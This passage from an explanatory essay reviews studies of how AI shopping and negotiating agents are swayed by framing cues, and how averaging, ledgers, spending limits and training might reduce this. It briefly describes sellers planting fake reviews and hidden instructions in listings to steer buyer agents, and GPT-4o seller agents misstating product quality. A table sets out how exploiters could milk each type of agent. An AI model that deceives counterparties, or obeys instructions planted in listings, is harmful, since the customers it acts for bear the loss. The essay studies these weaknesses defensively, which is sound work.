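| GPT-4o Mini | 20.6 | 34.3 | −4.0 | 11.8 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people. This is clearly true for ratings, but a rating is a fairly good reason to prefer a product. The evidence is weaker for the added messages. Only eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people in the condition that people also faced, and the human figure is uncertain because it comes from 30 participants. The average also includes "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the most effective messages, which improves the offer rather than just changing how it is framed.

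The messages had much more effect when the products matched, as GPT-5's last two figures show. This is partly what one would expect from an agent that uses a cue to break a tie. But tie-breaking can't explain why GPT-4o paid a premium of 13% or 20% in the price experiments.

Most of these models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the newest general-purpose models whose response to cues has been measured in money are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports more recent results from six models that operate a website through its graphical interface. With no cue, they would have picked each option about half the time. They picked a socially endorsed option about 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with a high reasoning setting. Reasoning did make them less likely to accept a preselected default, so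 it protects against some cues but not all, perhaps because agents treat popularity, but not a default, as a reason to choose an option. The rates for socially endorsed options are too close to 100% to show how much extra these agents would pay.

### Whether cue effects carry over better than values

Measurements of how cues affect a model's choices would be especially useful to a seller if they stayed accurate where measurements of the model's values did not. Within one model, the broad ranking of cues carries over well. GPT-4o ranked them similarly for headphones and coffee machines. The four popularity claims kept the same order across all four wordings of the shopping request.

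The effect sizes are less stable. The strongest popularity claim was worth between 16.4% and 24.7% depending on how Buecheler and colleagues worded the request, and under one wording the best-seller claim overtook the keep-or-return framing. The product also mattered. The best-seller claim was worth 10% on one pair of headphones and more than 26% on another. Twelve truthful rewrites of one full product description, all with the same facts and cues, moved its price-equivalent between 2.3% and 8.0%.

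Differences between models are even larger. The table gives price-equivalents for headphones. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

| Model | Best-seller claim | Expert recommendation | Keep-or-return framing | First position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 19.8% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1.2% |
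| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 9.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Jev | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

A cue that works on one model can backfire on another. GPT-4o nearly always picked the product that was almost out of stock, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 19% of the time. Input format also matters. When Jev received the same product cards as structured data instead of a chat prompt, the figure for the best-seller claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% for headphones and from 1.6% to more than 26% for coffee machines.

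These figures depend on both the strength of the cue and the AI's sensitivity to price. In a simple choice model, the price-equivalent is the first divided by the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the expert-recommended product 75% of the time at equal prices, so its price-equivalent of 1.6% partly reflects high sensitivity to price. Pooling can also hide exceptions. Sonnet's pooled result for the best-seller claim was 1.8%, but the median across the six individual pairs was 10.0%. For some products, a seller could therefore charge Sonnet much more than the table suggests.

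A customer's instructions can override a cue. When Cherep and colleagues told six models that the user doesn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of expert endorsements nearly vanished. When told that the user highly values such recommendations, the models followed the endorsement almost every time. A seller who measured the cue's effect without either instruction would mispredict how both customers' agents respond.

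Value maps have much the same strengths and weaknesses. In *PriceBench* (2026), six models that book on a user's behalf, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, kept favoring better reviews when the prompt's format changed or the model reasoned first. They also kept favoring lower prices in all but one case, where the effect was close to zero. Reusens and colleagues found that the dollar values of hotel features varied widely when they paraphrased the question. For each of GPT-4o's three strongest cues, the largest dollar value across the four wordings was 1.4 to 1.7 times the smallest. Exchange rates typically differed by a similar factor, about 1.55, between two writing tasks, but switching tasks is a bigger change than paraphrasing, and nobody has measured both kinds of map on the same agent.

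So there is little evidence that cue effects are more stable than values. Cues do have a practical advantage for a seller, who can use one sentence for many products and show it to the live agent without knowing anything about the customer.

### First offers and longer negotiations

When agents negotiate through messages, the order in which offers arrive is also part of the presentation, and a business can influence it by answering quickly. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, asked them questions, received proposals and paid. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Arriving first typically gave a proposal a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Position in the search results hardly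 affected the stronger models.

Accepting the first good offer can be sensible if waiting has a downside and later offers are no better. Like choice rates at equal prices, these percentages don't show how much cheaper a later offer would have to be for the agent to choose it. But when Bansal and colleagues gave agents a hundred search results instead of three in a related experiment, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

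They also let businesses add fake awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions to their descriptions. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more of their payments to the businesses that did this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, so a model can evidently resist crude falsehoods and still take the first offer it receives.

Longer exchanges give the other side more opportunities. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and homes for up to 30 rounds. Buyers sometimes went over the user's budget or paid more than the retail price they had seen at the start, and sellers sometimes sold below cost. The average discount depended more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. It varied by 14.9 percentage points between seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points between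 buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

Most of these losses come from weak arithmetic or poor bargaining, and the models are old, but one result concerns presentation. Buyers with large budgets accepted smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with small budgets, even though all were told to get the lowest possible price. A higher spending limit is no reason to accept a worse deal, so the budget acted as a frame. The seller doesn't write the budget, but could profit from its effect by holding out against agents that seem to have money to spend.

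### People who traded against themselves

The human precedent for trading between frames is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another, as the gamblers in Las Vegas did. The two frames are asking for a choice and asking for a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a college student who answered this way. One bet offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The other offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Both were worth about 385 points on average. The student chose the safer bet every time, but priced the riskier one at 550 points and the safer one at 400.

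Lichtenstein then sold him the riskier bet for 550 points, swapped it for the safer one, which he preferred, and bought that back for 401. He had no bet left and was down 149 points. Right after the swap, he noticed that he was losing money, laughed about his reasoning and agreed that he might change one of his answers. But he couldn't decide which, and at the end he still said he would be happier playing the safer bet.

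Later experiments included such trades, for example in *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985) and *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990). Chu and Chu put participants whose choices and prices conflicted through a cycle of losing trades. According to Loomes and colleagues, these participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit and applied the lesson to bets they hadn't seen before. Cherry and Shogren later found that people learned from made-up examples of money pumps, without losing anything themselves.

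People learn much less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets without a money pump. The gap between their buying and selling prices shrank, but the preference reversals did not fade. One explanation for improvement in markets is that people correct only the mistakes that cost them something. Someone who bids too much in an auction but is outbid anyway gets no signal that the bid was wrong. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) found that reversals became less one-sided over repeated auctions, but their participants also moved their prices towards earlier market prices, which can look like learning.

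Some reversals may come from random errors rather than framing. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz reanalyzed earlier experiments and found that choices and prices agreed better when people had a financial incentive to answer truthfully. With that incentive, stable preferences with random errors explained the data as well as any model could. A trader who mistook such errors for a lasting difference between two frames would overestimate the profit.

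### Agents that don't remember

An agent that starts every session from the same state can't learn from its losses as people do. The student caught on after two trades because he remembered the first. Such an agent would pay $118 and accept $102 in the hundredth round as readily as in the first, until it hit a spending limit or its principal checked the account. A record of past trades might be enough to stop this. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models contradicted themselves far less when they could see their earlier answers.

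Memory is less help against a single overpayment. The customer receives a working watch, and neither the customer nor the agent learns that the agent would have insisted on a lower price if the description had been plainer. Remembering the price could even do harm, because an agent that treats the $118 it paid last time as normal may overpay again, much as people in repeated auctions drift towards earlier market prices. A provider that sees thousands of purchases can more easily notice that a certain phrase goes with high prices than any one agent can.

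### Competition between sellers

A rival can copy a persuasive sentence for free, which limits what the first seller can gain. If both watches carry equally strong claims, the claims should roughly cancel, and a seller who still charges $17 more will lose most of the sales. Each seller has a reason to add the claim whatever the other does, even though neither has an advantage once both have added it. Sellers can even end up worse off. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites work by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr on web pages written to manipulate AI search assistants, in which recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers used the tactic.

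Some advantages are harder to copy. Only one product can truthfully claim to be the top seller, and a new company can't give itself a famous name. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a language model chose among ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, and recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Preferring a familiar name leaves its owner room to charge more, though the preference is not necessarily a mistake. Sellers can also compete for the first position on the page, but much of the gain then goes to the platform that sells the position.

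Competition alone does not keep sellers honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers, and only the sellers knew the quality of the goods. Sellers misstated quality when bad ratings were the only penalty, but did so less when they could back a claim with a deposit that went to any buyer who proved the claim false.

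Competition protects a customer only if the agent compares offers. When two similar watches appear on the same page, the agent can see that one costs $17 more, but an agent that accepts the first proposal it receives never finds out what a slower rival would have charged. The same applies to trading between frames. A second trader could offer to sell the agent the watch for $112 and buy it back for $108, which would cut the agent's loss from $16 a round to $4, but only if the agent waited for the better prices.

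## Reducing sensitivity to framing and its side effects

An agent's comparison of offers helps a customer only if it doesn't depend on how each offer is presented. The platform that runs the agent can reduce that dependence in several ways without changing the model, and a developer can try to remove it through training. The drawback is that when an agent answers the same way in every context, its preferences are easier to work out.

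### Averaging over orders and wordings

Before buying, the agent's software can present the same choice to the model in several orders and wordings and average the answers. If wording shifts the model's valuation of a watch by a random amount with standard deviation s, the average over k independent rewordings has a standard deviation of s/√k. If s is $10, the standard deviation of the average is $5 with four rewordings and $2.50 with 16.

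Rewordings put to a single model are unlikely to be fully independent. If any two of the shifts have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average is

s × √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k)

With r at 0.3, 16 rewordings leave $5.90, and no number of them gets below about $5.50.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging ratings across prompt wordings, using models that rate texts such as chat replies and summaries. Five models were given five wordings of each rating instruction. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ratings from repeats of one wording agreed at 0.89, while agreement between wordings averaged 0.40 in one summary of the results and 0.24 in another. People given the same rewordings agreed at 0.80. On three sets of texts that people had also rated, the models' ratings under the original wording correlated with the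 human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49. Averaging over all five wordings raised the correlation to 0.54 or 0.55.

Keeping only the ratings that more than half the wordings produced did better still on two of the three sets, at 0.62 and 0.63. But outside yes-or-no tasks, that much agreement occurred only 59% of the time, so some of the gain probably comes from leaving out the hard cases. A shopping agent could do something similar by returning a choice to the customer when different wordings lead to different choices. The procedure takes five times as many queries. A small program that predicted when the first answer would stand cut this to about twice as many and recovered 86% of the decisions.

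*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar benefit for models that score a robot's progress on a task. Averaging over paraphrases of the task reduced contradictions and errors.

A shopping agent that combines its preferences across several wordings of a prompt should average dollar values rather than count votes. Suppose it ranks three watches A > B > C under one wording, B > C > A under a second, and C > A > B under a third. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three favor A over B, two favor B over C, and two favor C over A. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle, which a trader could exploit as a money pump. Averaging gives each watch a single dollar value, so it can't produce a cycle.

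Averaging also can't remove the effect of a sentence that the seller wrote, because the sentence is in every version. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, an expert recommendation made up for a 25.7% price premium with GPT-4o when the recommended headphones came first, and a 13.1% premium when they came second. An agent that averaged its choices over both orders would still accept a premium of up to 19.8%.

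### Formats, records and limits

The platform can remove the best-seller claim by copying only fixed fields from each listing, such as price, battery life and water resistance. The benefit comes from discarding the other text, since the claim had a stronger effect when Jev received listings as structured data that still included it. Discarding text also removes some true and useful recommendations, but a platform could keep a field for sales figures that the shop itself supplies.

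Choosing a better frame is less promising. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) described auctions to AI bidders in terms of gains or losses. The loss version made them underbid more, and the gain version changed little. Spelling out what would happen after each possible bid worked better than either frame. Telling shopping agents to ignore position also mostly failed. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that instructions, step-by-step reasoning and adjustments to a model's internal activity each protect only partly or only in some settings.

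Showing the model related choices together works better, at least for forecasts. Contradictions nearly disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B gave all 14 probabilities at once. *From Prompts to Posteriors* attributes contradictions between separate chats to their lack of a shared record and recommends that agents carry an explicit statement of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. It leaves building such a system to future work.

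For trades, the record can be a ledger with a rule, such as one that forbids the agent to return to an earlier position with less money. This rule would stop the dean's money pump at the third offer, after two bribes, so it would prevent further rounds but not the first losses. The rule can also block a sensible sale, since an agent that bought a watch for $118 may be right to sell it for $102 if the market price has fallen.

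A price limit enforced by a payment program doesn't depend on how the model interprets its input. But a limit of $150 per purchase would not stop a trader from repeatedly selling the agent a watch for $118 and buying it back for $102, since every purchase is under the limit. A limit of $150 on total spending, net of sales, would allow three rounds and a loss of $48 before the program blocked the fourth purchase. Neither limit prevents an agent from paying $118 for a watch worth $100.

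It also matters who enforces the limit. In *MACS* (2026), a design for conversational shopping, the shopping agent turns the customer's message into fields such as budget and excluded brands, and the merchant's agent enforces them. This may be reliable, but it reveals the customer's budget to the merchant. A program on the customer's side could enforce the same limit without revealing it. The argument for ledgers and payment limits is based on how they work, because the experiments on framing have not tested either with an agent that spends money.

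### Training for consistency

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using theorems about consistent choice as a training signal. Under each theorem, a set of answers passes certain checks exactly when a single set of beliefs or preferences could have produced them all. A developer can therefore run the checks on made-up problems without knowing the right answers, and penalize the model in proportion to how badly its answers fail.

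For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers, the same quantity Andrews and Sarkar measured. For purchases, it comes from a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. Suppose an agent buys one coffee and two teas for $5 when coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2. When the prices swap, it buys two coffees and one tea, again for $5. Each time, the other basket cost only $4, so the two purchases imply opposite preferences. The contradiction goes away only if the test shrinks the $5 budget to 80% of its size, so that the $4 basket no longer counts as an option the agent turned down. The agent scores 0.8, and the penalty is 0.2. A third theorem covers choices that combine beliefs with preferences, such as dividing money between investments.

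Andrews suggests describing each problem in several ways and penalizing contradictions between the descriptions, which would target framing effects directly. No training experiment has tested this proposal. The problems would also need to be fairly hard, because GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on simple two-product versions of Afriat's test in a 2023 study that Andrews cites. A model can also pass every consistency check while pursuing bad aims.

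*Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) addresses the two weaknesses named in its title. According to Andrews, its repair processes the model's answers after the model has given them, so it corrects outputs without training the model.

The experimental evidence on a no-arbitrage training objective comes from *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, September 2026). The paper begins with an argument that learning to predict text produces framing effects. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from an author who denies it, but the first author wrote 60% of the text in one style and 40% of the text in another. A perfect predictor then gives the claim a 60% chance when the question is in the first style and a 40% chance when it is in the second. Someone could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40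 cents in the second style, sell it for 60 cents in the first, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the predictor already predicts the text perfectly. The argument covers only text prediction, and commercial models go through further training that could reduce the effect or add to it.

Dragonevskiy's remedy adds two terms to the usual training error:

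loss = task error + λ × (profit from betting against the answers) + μ × (squared error on facts with known answers)

The bets compare a statement with its negation. They also compare the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. When a first experiment left out the last term, the model's answers in some of the four training runs became consistent but inaccurate, either putting every statement near 50% or taking extreme values unrelated to the facts.

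With all three terms, ten runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave these averages:

| Measure on new questions | Ordinary training | Facts term only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from a statement and its negation, per $1 staked | 28.2 cents | 11.8 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Profit from the two formats, per $1 staked | 11.6 cents | 13.7 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Correct answers about facts | 83.2% | Not given | 84.8% |

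The betting term is clearly responsible for the improvement between formats, since the facts term alone produced none. About a third of the profit between formats remained. The method also worked on a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and on a phrasing of negation that was not in the training data. On a model with 7 billion parameters, it halved the profit between formats, but in one of four runs the model lost its factual accuracy. Four further runs with different settings avoided this problem.

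These experiments only put true-or-false questions to small models. None included a price, a product or a seller's listing, so it is only a reasonable guess that the method would make a shopping agent resist a best-seller claim. ROBORMBENCH offers some support from robotics, where penalizing a robot-scoring model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same task made it more consistent and more accurate, with no extra queries afterwards.

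Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the answers without training, by replacing each set with the nearest consistent set. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on statements paired with their negations but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, so making answers agree can also move them away from the truth.

Developers may have to target framing deliberately. *Behavioral Economics of AI* finds that advanced, large models often give rational answers to questions about beliefs, but that answers to questions about preferences become more like people's as models become more advanced or larger. However, training a model to treat two descriptions alike does harm if they differ in a way that matters. For example, an agent that learned to ignore the difference between "water-resistant" and "waterproof" would choose more consistently, but could buy a swimmer a watch that is unsuitable for swimming.

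### Four agents

Sensitivity to framing and inconsistency within a frame are separate weaknesses, and each combination gives an exploiter a different opportunity.

| Agent | How to exploit it | What the exploiter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive to framing, coherent within each frame | Raise its valuation with a sentence and overcharge, or buy and sell in different frames | Control over part of the presentation |
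| Sensitive to framing, incoherent within frames | Either of those methods, or a money pump or Dutch book found on a copy | Control over the presentation, or a close copy of the live context |
| Insensitive to framing, incoherent | A money pump or Dutch book found on a copy | Only the copy, and an agent that will make the trades |
| Insensitive to framing, coherent | Charge close to its price limit, or bet against a belief that is wrong | Its limit, or better information |

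Removing framing effects from an agent with incoherent preferences can make it worse off. If testing a copy of the agent reveals a cycle in its preferences, a chance remark in the live context might break that cycle. Once the agent ignores such remarks, the cycle persists with every customer. Developers should therefore fix contradictions within a single frame before removing framing effects, or fix both together, as Dragonevskiy's method does.

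An agent that is coherent and insensitive to framing avoids guaranteed losses but can still accept bad deals. If a watch is worth $150 to the customer and costs the seller $90, any price in between benefits both. A seller with no rival who knows that the agent will pay up to $150 can ask for $149 and refuse to go lower. The customer then gains $1 out of a possible $60. No consistency check would detect this, because accepting is better for the customer than going without the watch.

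Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. An agent that is always too sure a watch will last five years gives consistent answers and still loses money on bets about it. Dragonevskiy found that the 7-billion-parameter model was nearly certain of most answers before any special training, so some of its measured consistency probably came from overconfidence.

### Whether to keep some sensitivity

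The earlier pricing example gives a rough idea of how much more a seller could earn if preferences were more stable. Watch A's average lead of $19 varied by $10 between contexts, and the seller earned the most, about $32 per visit, by raising the price about $8. If the variation between contexts fell to $2, a map made in 20 contexts would miss the average answer in a new one by about $2.1 instead of $10.3. The best price increase would then be about $11, and the seller would earn about $38 per visit, close to the $39 it could earn if it could copy every customer's context.

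This probably exaggerates the side effect, because a well-designed remedy doesn't remove real differences between customers. Suppose those differences account for $8 of variation and framing for $6, for a total of $10 because the squares add. Removing all the framing effects then raises the seller's best increase by less than $1.

Leaving the agent sensitive to framing costs the customer more. If a best-seller claim adds $17 to the agent's valuation of watch A without giving it useful information, A's lead grows to $36 and the seller's best price increase grows to about $22. The customer then pays $14 more because of the claim, compared with at most $3 more because the agent is stable. The comparison would favor the sensitive agent only if the rival's listing carried an equally strong claim that canceled out the first.

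Sensitivity to framing could therefore be worth keeping when the exploiter needs to know the agent's preferences precisely, has no influence over what the agent reads, and can't copy its context. Waiting would also make sense if the repair fixed framing sensitivity but left preference cycles in place. Even then, the agent would sometimes pick the worse watch because of a frame that nobody chose. Secret prompts can hide a stable agent's preferences without causing such mistakes, while randomized prompts hide them only by changing what the agent buys.

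A customer can also keep some of the bargaining surplus by setting a fixed limit below what the watch is worth. Suppose the watch is worth $150 to the customer, the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from $50 to $150, and the seller knows the limit and charges that amount. With a limit of $150, the customer gains nothing. With a limit of $100, the customer gains $50 half the time, an average of $25, and goes without a watch the other half. This works only if the seller believes the limit won't change, so it is better to set it in a payment program than in a prompt that the model might reinterpret. Keeping the true limit private is better still, if possible, because it doesn't require giving up half the deals.
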